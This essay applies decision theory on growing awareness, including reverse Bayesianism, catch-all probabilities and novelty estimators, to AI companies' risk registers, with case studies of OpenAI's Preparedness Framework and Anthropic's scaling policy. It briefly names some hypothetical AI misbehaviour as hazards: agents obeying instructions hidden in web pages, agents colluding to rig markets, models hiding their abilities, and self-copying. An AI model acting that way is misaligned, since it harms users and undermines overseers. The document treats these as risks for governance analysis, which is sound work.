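A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and he becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that his birthday is coming up and that they may be planning a surprise party, which he had not considered. Suppose he had given 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to their being just friends, and he now gives 0.5 to a party. If there is no party, his old credences still apply, and if there is one, the two are just friends. His credence in an affair becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and in friendship 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6. The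 odds have gone from four to one in favour of an affair to three to two against. It would be odd to say he should have kept the odds at four to one.

Their example from science is special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists had views on whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed, and those views changed after Einstein proposed a theory they had never considered. This example is less clean than the party, because physicists also came to accept the theory, and some of the change must reflect the evidence for it.

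Refinement can have the same effect. The film-goer realises that foreign films vary in how difficult their language is. She knows that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects the language to be easy, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she first gave thrillers and comedies a credence of 0.5 each. She now gives easy language a credence of 0.8, and thinks a thriller has a 0.7 chance if the language is easy and a 0.3 chance if it is hard. Her credence in a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

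One objection is that she already knew about the owner and is only now doing reasoning she should have done earlier. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had most of what she needed for the inference but lacked a link, which she gained by becoming aware of language difficulty. In their book they add that if her earlier beliefs were flawed, it is hard to see why she should have to preserve their ratios.

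A register can face the same problem. Suppose the developer's staff had always pictured AI agents that take orders only from their users, and a colleague points out that an agent might also obey orders hidden in a web page it reads. This possibility could make some of the existing rows more likely, but it isn't a rival cause of incidents, so it doesn't need its own row. The staff give a credence of 0.10 to their agents obeying such orders. They keep the old figures for the case where the agents don't obey. For the case where the agents do, the staff put the chance of a cyberattack at 0.30 and leave biological misuse and runaway research at 0.02 each.

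The new probability of a cyberattack is 0.90 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.084. Biological misuse stays at 0.02, so a cyberattack is now 4.2 times as likely, up from three times. The total risk is 0.124, above the pause threshold. Under reverse Bayesianism, the discovery counts as refinement, and the old rows would have stayed the same, for a total of 0.10.

### A condition for keeping the ratio

Steele and Stefánsson try to say when the old ratio is safe. Let N stand for "at least one of the newly considered possibilities is true". The discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison between two old possibilities, A and B, if either

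P+(A | N) = P+(B | N) = 0, or

P+(A | N) / P+(B | N) = P(A) / P(B).

In words, the condition holds if the new possibilities exclude both A and B, or if supposing that one of the new possibilities is true leaves the odds of A against B unchanged. Collusion between agents meets the condition in the original register because it excludes every old row. The surprise party does not, because the odds of an affair against friendship were four to one, but they are zero if there is a party.

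In an early draft, they proposed keeping the ratio whenever this condition holds. Mahtani's coin is a counterexample. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the condition holds, but the rule again makes tails more likely than heads, even though the coin is fair. Steele and Stefánsson therefore added a second requirement in the book. The person's new credences in A and B must equal her old ones on the supposition that the world is as she used to picture it. For the coin, that supposition is "heads or lion". From the table above, the lion's probability on that supposition is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. It used to be 0.5, so the requirement isn't met and the rule no longer applies.

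When both requirements hold, the ratio stays the same as a matter of arithmetic. In an expansion, the new credence in A is

P+(A) = P+(A | old picture) × P+(old picture) + P+(A | N) × P+(N),

and the same goes for B. The first terms for A and B stand in the old ratio, by the second requirement. The last terms either stand in the old ratio too or are both zero, so the sums do as well.

This makes the result safe but rather empty, and Steele and Stefánsson say they don't mean it as a norm. The requirements refer to P+, the credences a person has after the discovery, so she can't use the requirements to work out what those credences should be. The circularity is even worse with refinement. A film's language is either easy or hard, so N is certain, and the condition is only a test of whether the ratio has changed. They conclude more broadly that awareness growth has no general conservative rule,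 because no clear line separates the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it doesn't.

A register-keeper can still use the condition by asking staff whether the new hazard, if real, makes one of the old rows more likely compared with another. Staff can often answer that before they have settled any totals. The answer was no for collusion and is plainly yes for hidden text.

### Attempts to rescue the rule

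A defender can say that these examples combine two events. The man first becomes aware of the party, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson call this reply ad hoc, because nothing that happens after he becomes aware could count as learning. Mahtani points out a further problem in the guest's case. If the first step keeps all the ratios by giving the second tenant a probability of zero, conditionalization can never raise that probability.

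Separating the steps does make sense when a discovery comes with a report. If a rival company announced that its agents had obeyed hidden text, the developer's staff could first enter the possibility and then update on the announcement, and an auditor could check each step. But separating the steps does not help with the pause. When the staff thought of model-led attacks, they had no new evidence to update on, so there is no second step, and they disagree about how to carry out the first.

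Another defence is that the old and new possibilities only look the same. "A tenant is singing" might mean one thing to a guest who knows of one tenant and another to a guest who has thought of two. If so, there is no old ratio to break. Mahtani warns that if every change in awareness creates a new set of propositions, reverse Bayesianism never applies.

Roussos (2024) develops this thought more carefully in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, dividing awareness growth into two stages. In the first, awareness revision, a person works out how her new list relates to the old one, including which entries on the two lists are the same. In the second, belief extension, she assigns credences to the new list. Roussos argues that Mahtani's examples cause trouble because theorists skipped the first stage, and that a reformulated reverse Bayesianism can handle them if it takes the result of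 that stage as an input.

The developer must therefore decide whether the old "cyberattack" row is the same entry as the new broad heading or the new narrow one. Once the staff have decided, the rule gives them 0.10 or 0.118. Roussos leaves open how people make that identification. He proposes that they do it conservatively, by keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities that the discovery hasn't disturbed, but he works this out only for a special case. The proposal doesn't settle the developer's dispute, but it does suggest that the staff should agree on what the old heading meant before anyone calculates a total. Preferably, people who don't know which answer leads to a pause should make that decision.

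De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is refinement and there is no such thing as expansion. If so, the dispute takes a different form. Her example is someone who receives a wrapped book, wonders whether it is a novel or a poetry collection, and has never heard of short stories. Under standard probability theory, a person who has a credence in a claim must also have one in its negation, so the recipient already has a credence in a catch-all, "neither a novel nor poetry". On hearing about short stories, the recipient splits the catch-all into "short stories" and "something else", and the other two entries stay as they were.

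Critics of catch-alls say that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a possibility whose content they can't describe. De Canson replies that people often can. If the recipient knows that her friend loves experimental literature, she has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. Some named possibilities are also no easier to judge. A layperson who hears that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are the candidates for a fundamental theory of physics understands neither any better than "some other theory". This seems right, and it removes the main reason for treating catch-alls as a special case.

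De Canson's argument doesn't settle which row the developer should split, because it concerns how to represent awareness growth, which she distinguishes from the norms that should govern it. The developer could split model-led attacks from "cyberattack" or from a row for other causes, if the register has one. Having such a row would make the dispute matter somewhat less. If the staff keep the old totals when they split a row, the total risk stays the same whichever row they choose, because both rows already counted towards it. But they would still disagree about whether people-led attacks were now at 0.04 or 0.06, and they would have needed a number for "other causes" beforehand.

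### Doubts about the old numbers

The developer's staff were probably never very sure of their 0.06. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that even slight doubt can make a person appear to break the rule. In his model, a person has several candidate sets of probabilities, weights each by how much she trusts it, and acts on the one with the greatest weight. When her awareness grows, she updates every candidate by reverse Bayesianism, gives each candidate's updates the same total weight the candidate had before, and again acts on the single set with the greatest weight.

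Suppose a security analyst is unsure whether the next severe attack will come from criminals or a state. She considers two sets of probabilities and adopts the one with more weight. The first, with a weight of 0.9, makes criminals and a state equally likely. The second, with a weight of 0.1, gives criminals a probability of 2/3. Then she learns about hidden text, and each possibility splits according to whether the attackers use it. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how to divide each possibility's probability between its two parts. She sees ten reasonable ways to do it for the first set, so each gets a weight of 0.09. She sees only one for the second, which assigns 1/2 to criminals using hidden text and 1/6 to each of the other three possibilities, and it keeps the full weight of 0.1. That set now has the most weight, so she adopts it. Her credence in criminals rises from 1/2 to 2/3,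 even though she followed reverse Bayesianism at every stage.

Schipper says readers can take this as either a criticism or a generalisation of the rule. He thinks the original rule suits ordinary discoveries better than transformative ones, which may shatter a person's reasons for her old beliefs. As advice for a company, the procedure has a weakness. The analyst changed her mind because she could think of more ways to divide one candidate than the other, which has nothing to do with criminals or states. If she had averaged her candidates by weight, her credence in criminals would have been about 0.52 both before and after. The model gives a register-keeper a reason to record how firmly the staff hold each figure, but it doesn't identify which discoveries are transformative or settle how large the new row should be.

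### Starting again from the evidence

Perhaps no norm connects the old probabilities to the new ones. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, starts with someone who knows nothing useful about her friend Jan's politics and gives 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. She still has no relevant evidence, so she gives each of the four positions 1/4, as she would have done if she had known about them from the start. Her credence that Jan is some kind of liberal has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. This violates reverse Bayesianism, but Pettigrew thinks she has done nothing irrational.

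He then asks what six of philosophers' arguments for conditionalization support when awareness grows but evidence does not, and finds that they support different conclusions. Two of them show that a plan to conditionalize has the best expected results, judged by the person's current credences. But she has no credences about how her awareness might grow, because she would already need to be aware of the new possibilities to have them. She therefore can't work out the expected results of any plan, and these two arguments don't limit what she may believe afterwards.

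According to two more arguments, her present credences must be a weighted average of the ones she might move to. Otherwise, she will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, or hold credences that are less accurate than some alternative however things turn out. The same requirement applies when her awareness grows, but it permits very strange plans. Someone who thinks Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right could plan to raise her credence in the right to 7/12 if she discovers a distinction within the left, as long as she would also raise her credence in the left to 7/12 if she discovers a distinction within the right.

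The last two arguments concern which new credences are best, judged by the old ones. For refinement, keeping all the old credences is best, as reverse Bayesianism requires. For expansion, the old credences can't determine which new ones are best, because they don't cover the new possibility. Even for refinement, a person has to keep her old credences only while she still trusts them. Pettigrew argues that awareness growth often gives her reason to stop trusting them, because she set them using an incomplete list of possibilities.

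Occasionally she must change her old probabilities. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, then learns that Jan might instead be a leftist. At her old probabilities, she would have paid £1 for each of three bets, one on each original position, that return £3 if correct. Together the bets break even if Jan holds one of those positions and lose £3 if Jan is a leftist. Once she sees this, she should lower at least one of the three probabilities, though the argument doesn't show which.

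The loss of trust is usually local. News about leftists makes her doubt her estimates of Jan's politics but not her estimate of the white rhino population. According to Pettigrew, people tend to drop an old credence when they realise that, had they known of the new possibility, they would have started with different credences and the same evidence would have led them to a different figure. They are then free to set new starting credences over the longer list and update those on all their evidence. He is describing what people do, and he denies that any norm determines when they must stop trusting an old credence.

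Even so, this is the most usable advice from any of the critics. The staff can go down the register and ask of each row whether they would have entered a different figure if they had known about the new hazard at the time. Knowing about collusion would not have changed any of the figures, so they keep the old ratios. Knowing about hidden text would have changed the figure for cyberattacks but not the one for biological misuse, so they estimate cyberattacks again from the evidence and leave the biological misuse row alone. This approach keeps much of what made reverse Bayesianism attractive.

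The way the friend spread her credence over Jan's politics would be a bad model here. Her credence that Jan was a liberal rose only because somebody drew a distinction among liberals. Similarly, if a company had no evidence about three causes of incidents and treated them as equally likely, it could raise cyberattacks' share of the total risk from one third to two thirds by listing four kinds of cyberattack instead of one. Pettigrew considers the objection that ordoliberals are only a subcategory and don't belong on the same level as centrists. He replies that political labels have no fixed hierarchy that credences must respect. Hazard headings don't have one either, which gives a company that must stay under a threshold a reason to re-estimate a row only when the discovery does more than divide a hazard into finer categories.

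Whether the disputed pause is required depends on how the staff arrived at the 0.06. If they estimated what known hacking groups might do, they would keep that figure for people-led attacks and add another for model-led attacks, which means pausing. If they forecast the damage from attacks of all kinds, the 0.06 already includes model-led attacks, so the total stays the same and work continues. If nobody can remember or reconstruct the reasoning, the developer has two defensible totals, one above its 0.11 threshold and one below, and has to decide whether its promise to pause applies.

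## OpenAI's entry for "unknown unknowns", 2023 to 2026

A row for "other causes" might have spared the developer some of that dispute. OpenAI included such a row in its published framework for sixteen months, then removed it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. Staff would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category, before and after safeguards. OpenAI promised not to release a model rated above Medium after safeguards, and to stop developing one still rated above High.

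The company conceded that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a separate workstream to look for "unknown unknowns". Its Preparedness team was responsible for following research and observed misuse, and for proposing any new category, with suggested wording and the evidence for and against. Proposals went to a cross-company advisory group and then to the leadership, whom the board could overrule. The team could ask for a fast track if a severe risk developed quickly. Madry, who led the team, repeated the commitment to seek out unknown unknowns in a statement on a US Senate website.

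As a procedure for handling awareness growth, this was fairly good. A named team had the job of looking, and the fast track allowed the company to act before it had finished rewriting its policy. The row itself was less useful. OpenAI printed a sample scorecard, with ratings invented for illustration:

| Category | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
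| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Low | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Low |
| Unknown unknowns | Low | Low |

OpenAI defined every level and gave examples of tests for the first four rows, but did neither for the fifth, unknown unknowns. "Low" meant that a category was not yet a significant problem, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that about hazards nobody had thought of. Without a definition of "High", the row could not trigger OpenAI's promise to hold back a model. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls how he would have rated GPT-4 Turbo on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). He gave unknown unknowns 2.2, the highest of his five scores, and the framework offered no way to tell whether that was too high.

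The workstream did produce a contest, in which OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best descriptions of an unusual but plausible way to cause a catastrophe with its models. It received hundreds of entries. The winners included ways to set off a financial crisis, crash planes through their radio frequencies and tamper with patients' doses of medicine. Another winning entry, on running ransomware attacks at scale, refined the existing cybersecurity category. The financial crisis did not clearly belong to any of the four existing categories, so it looks more like an expansion of the list. But roughly 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, which OpenAI was already tracking.

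### Five conditions for a row

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no entry for unknown unknowns. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability can become a tracked category only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's. The table applies these criteria to collusion between AI agents, the hazard the hypothetical developer discovered.

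| Criterion | What it requires | Collusion between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Staff can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm | Yes, agents could rig a market |
| Measurable | Staff can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Not on the day of discovery |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possibly, in a large market |
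| Net new | Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of 2021 | Arguable, since human traders already collude |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Yes for a crash, perhaps not for slow overcharging |

The second criterion is hard to meet for a new hazard. OpenAI writes that it "can construct or adopt" a test, so on a generous reading the test need not exist yet. The developer's staff could probably build a simulated market with several agents within weeks. But they would also have to show that collusion in the simulation closely tracks the potential for harm in a real market. To do that, they need to understand how the harm comes about, and they usually don't when the hazard is new.

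OpenAI seems to apply the criterion strictly. It left autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself, off the tracked list because the account of how it would cause harm was not mature enough. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This restriction limits what OpenAI can test but does not make nuclear weapons less dangerous.

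Hazards that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become research categories. OpenAI started with five: nuclear and radiological weapons, and four that together cover its concern about models acting on their own. It promises to work out how each could lead to harm, develop tests, and publish summaries where feasible. It also lists possible responses, such as assuming a cautious upper limit on a model's abilities if the model might be hiding them. But research categories have no capability thresholds of their own, so making collusion one of them would not by itself delay a release.

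There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because a threshold that nobody can test for either never triggers or triggers whenever somebody is nervous, and the research category at least gets the hazard written down. But the category still requires a hazard that somebody can name. A hazard nobody has thought of fails the first criterion because nobody can trace its causal path, so the 2023 row had no place in the new scheme.

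Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once an unknown becomes known, whereas the old entry was meant to treat unknowns as a threat before anyone had identified them. He is right about the difference, although the old entry had no defined levels and so did little to achieve that. The loss of the workstream probably matters more, because the 2025 text no longer makes anyone responsible for looking for new hazards. It does provide for responding to discoveries, since OpenAI consults its own researchers and outside experts and reviews the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

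### Persuasion leaves the list and returns

In 2023, OpenAI defined every risk level for persuasion. A Medium model could write something as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece. A Critical one could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI also sketched tests, such as checking whether political articles written by a model changed readers' beliefs and whether its phishing emails fooled employees.

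The 2025 version dropped persuasion entirely rather than making it a research category. Recent models had already reached Medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was only part of the company's safety work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the replacements as rules for how models behave, limits on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

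OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria but did not say which one it failed. The failed criterion is very unlikely to have been "measurable", because the company had already sketched tests for persuasion. OpenAI could reasonably exclude opinion pieces as not "severe", but not persuasion at the Critical level as the company itself had described it. Mowshowitz guesses that persuasion failed the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, and replies that people whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo the harm.

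OpenAI still knew about persuasion as a risk when it changed the list, and it cited no new evidence that persuasion was less dangerous. It could have made the change without revising its estimate of the risk, though outsiders could easily assume otherwise.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 the company also added lower thresholds in some domains to catch less extreme risks sooner, whereas OpenAI had abolished its Low and Medium levels the year before.

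Manipulation then reappeared in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May as an explanation of how the company's practices fit new laws in California and Europe. One of the framework's four categories is harmful manipulation, which is also on the European Code of Practice's list of risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no levels for it. The company estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but not of this one, and says that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

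The Preparedness Framework remains in force, so OpenAI now keeps two registers that list different hazards and set different thresholds for harm. The newer one covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older one covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The registers can therefore differ without contradicting each other, but whether OpenAI lists manipulation now depends on the register.

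### What a row for the unforeseen could mean

A company that wants a catch-all row needs some idea of what to put in it. In the original theory of reverse Bayesianism, a decision-maker always believes her list of possible consequences is complete, even after events have repeatedly shown otherwise. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, correct this by adding one more possible consequence, "none of the above".

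Their example is a patient choosing between an established medicine and a newly approved one. Each may succeed, fail or have an effect nobody has foreseen ("none of the above"). Of the nine resulting states, four are fully described, and the other five include "none of the above" for at least one medicine.

Suppose the patient is sure that the old medicine has no unforeseen effects, and gives it a 0.70 chance of success. She gives the new one a 0.75 chance of success, a 0.15 chance of failure and a 0.10 chance of an unforeseen effect. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unforeseen effect u, the old medicine has an expected value of 0.70 and the new one 0.75 + 0.10u. She should take the new medicine unless u is below −0.5. If she had ignored the unforeseen effect and scaled up the other two chances, the new medicine would have had an expected value of 0.83 and seemed clearly better.

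A developer faces a similar choice between keeping a familiar model and replacing it with a new one. The catch-all matters here because one option is more likely than the other to bring surprises. If both medicines had a 0.10 chance of an unforeseen effect, and the patient valued the two effects equally, the 0.10u terms would cancel out.

When somebody discovers a new consequence, it moves out of "none of the above", and a new "none of the above" covers whatever is still unknown. The probabilities of the fully described states keep their old ratios to one another, as reverse Bayesianism requires. The probability left for the unknown can fall, rise or stay the same. Each region that explorers mapped left less of the Earth to discover, but discovering the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had known to ask. A register-keeper who simply subtracts each new hazard from the catch-all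 is assuming that every discovery leaves less to discover.

Any value for u looks arbitrary, because nobody can describe the unforeseen effect, which could be a rash or death. Karni and Vierø reply that u expresses an attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement, and that choices can reveal it. They consider only bets that somebody could settle, so they allow a promise to deliver "whatever new consequence turns up" in a state where one does turn up, and exclude it in a state where none does. This makes u observable in principle, but an official's nervousness about the unknown does not justify her decision.

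They also point out that their account of how beliefs change doesn't depend on u. A company can therefore keep a probability for the unforeseen without assigning it a value. The probability alone is enough for a register, but not for a decision about a release.

There is a better reply to the objection when the register covers severe incidents. OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of people hurt or the money lost, whatever the cause. Readers of the entry "A severe incident from a cause not listed here" therefore know roughly how bad the result would be, even though the cause isn't described. Staff can value that about as well as they can value a severe cyberattack. The objection still applies to harms that nobody would think to count in deaths or dollars.

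### Leaving the number blank

Some philosophers would include the catch-all but give it no number. In *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) argues against assigning it a starting probability or a likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true). The likelihood is especially hard to set because unknown theories could predict almost anything. He defends Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal to leave both values indefinite.

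Let t be the unknown probability of a severe incident from some other cause in the hypothetical developer's original register. For any value of t, a cyberattack is three times as likely as biological misuse, and evidence that is twice as probable given a cyberattack as given biological misuse raises those odds to six to one. This suits scientists who want to compare the theories they have.

Leaving t blank works less well for a company with a threshold. As before, the developer has to pause once the new row exceeds about 0.011, and without a value for t, nobody can tell whether the promise to pause applies. The staff could instead leave out the catch-all, since Romanovskiy also finds that the existing arguments for always including one fail, but that would in effect set t to zero.

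### Estimating the chance of a surprise from past surprises

Past surprises offer a way to fill in the blank. The economists Grant and Quiggin argue that people who have repeatedly discovered things they had missed should infer that there are probably more. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper 2022) connects this kind of reasoning with formulas that statisticians use to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to an unseen species, even though they can't name the species in advance.

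The oldest rule, which the mathematician Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, says that after T observations, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is 1/(T + 1). An urn that starts with one black ball illustrates the rule. Each ball drawn goes back with one more ball, which is a new colour if the drawn ball was black and the same colour if it was not. Drawing the black ball represents finding something new. After T draws it is one of T + 1 balls, so the chance of drawing it falls as the urn fills.

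A more general rule has two parameters:

chance of a new type = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

chance of known type j = (n_j − α) / (T + θ)

Here k is the number of types seen so far and n_j is the number of times type j has occurred. A higher θ means the person expected more novelty at the start. The parameter α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how much each past novelty raises her expectation of another. Setting α to 0 gives a rule from the geneticist Warren Ewens, and setting θ to 1 as well gives De Morgan's.

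Suppose a developer has logged ten incidents of four types: five account takeovers, three data leaks and one each of two other types. The table shows the chance that the next incident will be of a new type, and what that chance would be if the ten incidents had been of eight types.

| Rule | Four types in ten incidents | Eight types in ten incidents |
|---|---|---|
| De Morgan | 1/11 = 0.09 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
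| Ewens, θ = 2 | 2/12 = 0.17 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Two parameters, α = 0.5, θ = 1 | 3/11 = 0.27 | 5/11 = 0.45 |

Only the two-parameter rule reflects Grant and Quiggin's point. Under the other two rules, a developer who has logged many surprises expects no more in the future than one who has logged few.

Suppose that the first developer's eleventh incident is of a new type. Under the two-parameter rule, the chance that the next incident is an account takeover falls from 4.5/11 to 4.5/12, and the chance of a data leak falls from 2.5/11 to 2.5/12. Takeovers are still 1.8 times as likely as leaks, so the rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism, as do the other two. The rule also gives the new type a probability of 0.5/12, or about 0.04, which reverse Bayesianism alone does not determine. The chance of yet another new type rises from 0.27 to 0.29. Under De Morgan's rule it would have fallen from 1/11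 to 1/12, even though the developer had just seen an incident of a new type.

These figures are shares of incidents, so they need converting before they can go into the hypothetical register. Suppose severe incidents follow the same pattern as the ten in the log, and the listed causes keep their proportions. If unlisted causes account for 3/11 of the risk, the catch-all row gets about 0.036 and the total risk is about 0.133, so the developer has to pause. If they account for 1/11, as under De Morgan's rule, the row gets about 0.010 and the total is about 0.109, just under the limit. The choice of parameters therefore determines whether the developer has to pause. Schipper shows how to work out a person's parameters from her choices between bets, but this doesn't establish what she ought to believe.

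The rules also assume that every observation comes from the same process, so the order in which known and new types appear does not matter. But developers replace their models every few months, so last year's incidents may be a poor guide to what a more capable model will do. Staff must also agree on what counts as a new type, which is where the dispute about model-led attacks began. The formulas are still useful as a rough check. A developer that logs a new type of incident every few months, but whose register makes no allowance for unlisted causes, is very probably underestimating its total risk.

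### Who is looking

In their study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%.

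All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks, so they offer hardly anything to copy. Amazon and the technology company G42 mention that red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, may turn up new risks. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". OpenAI had the highest overall score for risk identification, at 32%, but did no better than the others on unknown risks.

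Stelling and colleagues want companies to commit to a process explicitly meant to find categories of risk, or routes to harm, that nobody has identified. Their main example is open-ended red-teaming. They also want companies to use the findings in their accounts of how their models could cause harm, and no company scored above 10% on that either. They consider this more urgent for AI than for older industries, which improved by learning from accidents, because some AI harms may be irreversible and dangerous abilities can appear suddenly.

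The scores cover what companies have written in their frameworks, not what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, but research papers did not count. OpenAI's 2023 framework would probably have scored better on this criterion than the 2025 version did, because it included a dedicated team and a route for proposing new categories.

It is also unclear who at OpenAI would do this work now. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team remains. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

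## Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to 2026: what happens to earlier commitments

A company that rewrites its framework has to decide what happens to the promises in the old one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It gave reasons for most of the changes, so outsiders can compare those reasons with what happened to the earlier promises.

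### Keeping the letter, keeping the purpose or starting again

A commitment is the best plan its maker could think of at the time. Suppose the hypothetical developer had promised to pause if a new model passed either of two tests, one for helping with biological weapons and one for hacking. The staff counted a pause as a loss of 1 unit and a severe incident as a loss of 50, so pausing is worthwhile when carrying on would add more than 1/50, or 0.02, to the chance of an incident. They set each pass mark at the point where they expected a model to add that much.

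The next model fails both tests, so neither calls for a pause. Then somebody thinks of a new hazard, collusion between agents, and the staff estimate that it adds 0.03 to the probability of an incident. The developer can follow the exact wording of its promise and continue work, with an expected loss of 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, compared with a loss of 1 from pausing. Or it can apply the purpose of the promise to the new hazard and pause, because 0.03 is above the break-even probability of 0.02.

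The developer can instead decide again, using everything it now knows. A rival has caught up since it made the promise, and the staff think a pause would now mean a loss of 2 units. This raises the break-even point to 2/50, or 0.04, so the developer continues work.

| Treatment of the promise | Collusion adds 0.03 | A later model passes the hacking test and adds 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the letter | Continue | Pause |
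| Carry over the purpose | Pause | Pause |
| Choose afresh | Continue | Continue |

Collusion is unrelated to hacking, but a developer that reconsiders when to pause after discovering collusion no longer pauses for hacking either. It changes its decision because of competition from a rival, not because of the discovery.

People on online decision theory forums have proposed a way to avoid this, called open-minded updatelessness. An updateless person chooses the policy that looks best before the evidence arrives and sticks to it afterwards, even if the evidence makes another action look better. Other people can then rely on her, but her policy may be poor if she had thought of few possibilities when she chose it. The open-minded version lets her revise the policy when she becomes aware of a new possibility. She goes back to her earlier standpoint, adds the new possibility, and asks what she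 would have committed to then. Evidence about possibilities she had already considered still doesn't release her from the policy.

The developer's staff knew from the start that a rival might catch up. If that was a good reason not to pause, they should have written an exception for it into the promise, and the discovery of collusion does not justify adding one now. So they pause, which seems the right answer, but the method has weaknesses. The staff have to decide, with no rule to guide them, what probability they would have given collusion before anyone had thought of it. A company can also pretend that it had never thought of something.

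Steele and Stefánsson point out that new awareness always surprises people, but that people can learn which situations tend to bring it. Building a more capable model every few months is one such situation. A company that does this can settle in advance who will decide how to respond to a new hazard and how quickly, even though it can't promise a particular response to a hazard it hasn't imagined.

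No contract can cover every event, so economists who study incomplete contracts ask who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out and how the parties can renegotiate. Both sides normally have to agree to change a contract, but a scaling policy has only one side. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it doesn't need the agreement of anyone who relied on the old text.

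### Safety levels, 2023 to 2025

The first version set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale of increasingly dangerous models and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had developed models at the level below. This was a sensible way to commit with limited awareness, because the company bound itself to a procedure and left the details until it knew more.

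Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't naturally fall into levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. This keeps part of the original purpose, but an upgrade normally happens because a model has reached, or may have reached, a threshold already on the list. A hazard that isn't on the list would not trigger an upgrade or the review that comes with it.

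Version 2.0, in October 2024, had already changed most of the rules on testing. Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six because it found that the shorter one led to rushed work. It also stopped fixing the tests in advance, partly because predefined tests "may miss emerging risks". On its policy page, Anthropic admitted four lapses in the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk, and the longer interval was part of its remedy for the missed deadline.

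The 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for any model able to survive and copy itself. In one of two changes affecting the list of hazards, version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to more tests and preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats.

The company also added a threshold for models that can greatly advance AI research. This is the closest the policy has come to adding a new kind of hazard, but the hazard was already known. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had described machines that design better machines. Anthropic may also have changed its estimate of how likely the hazard was.

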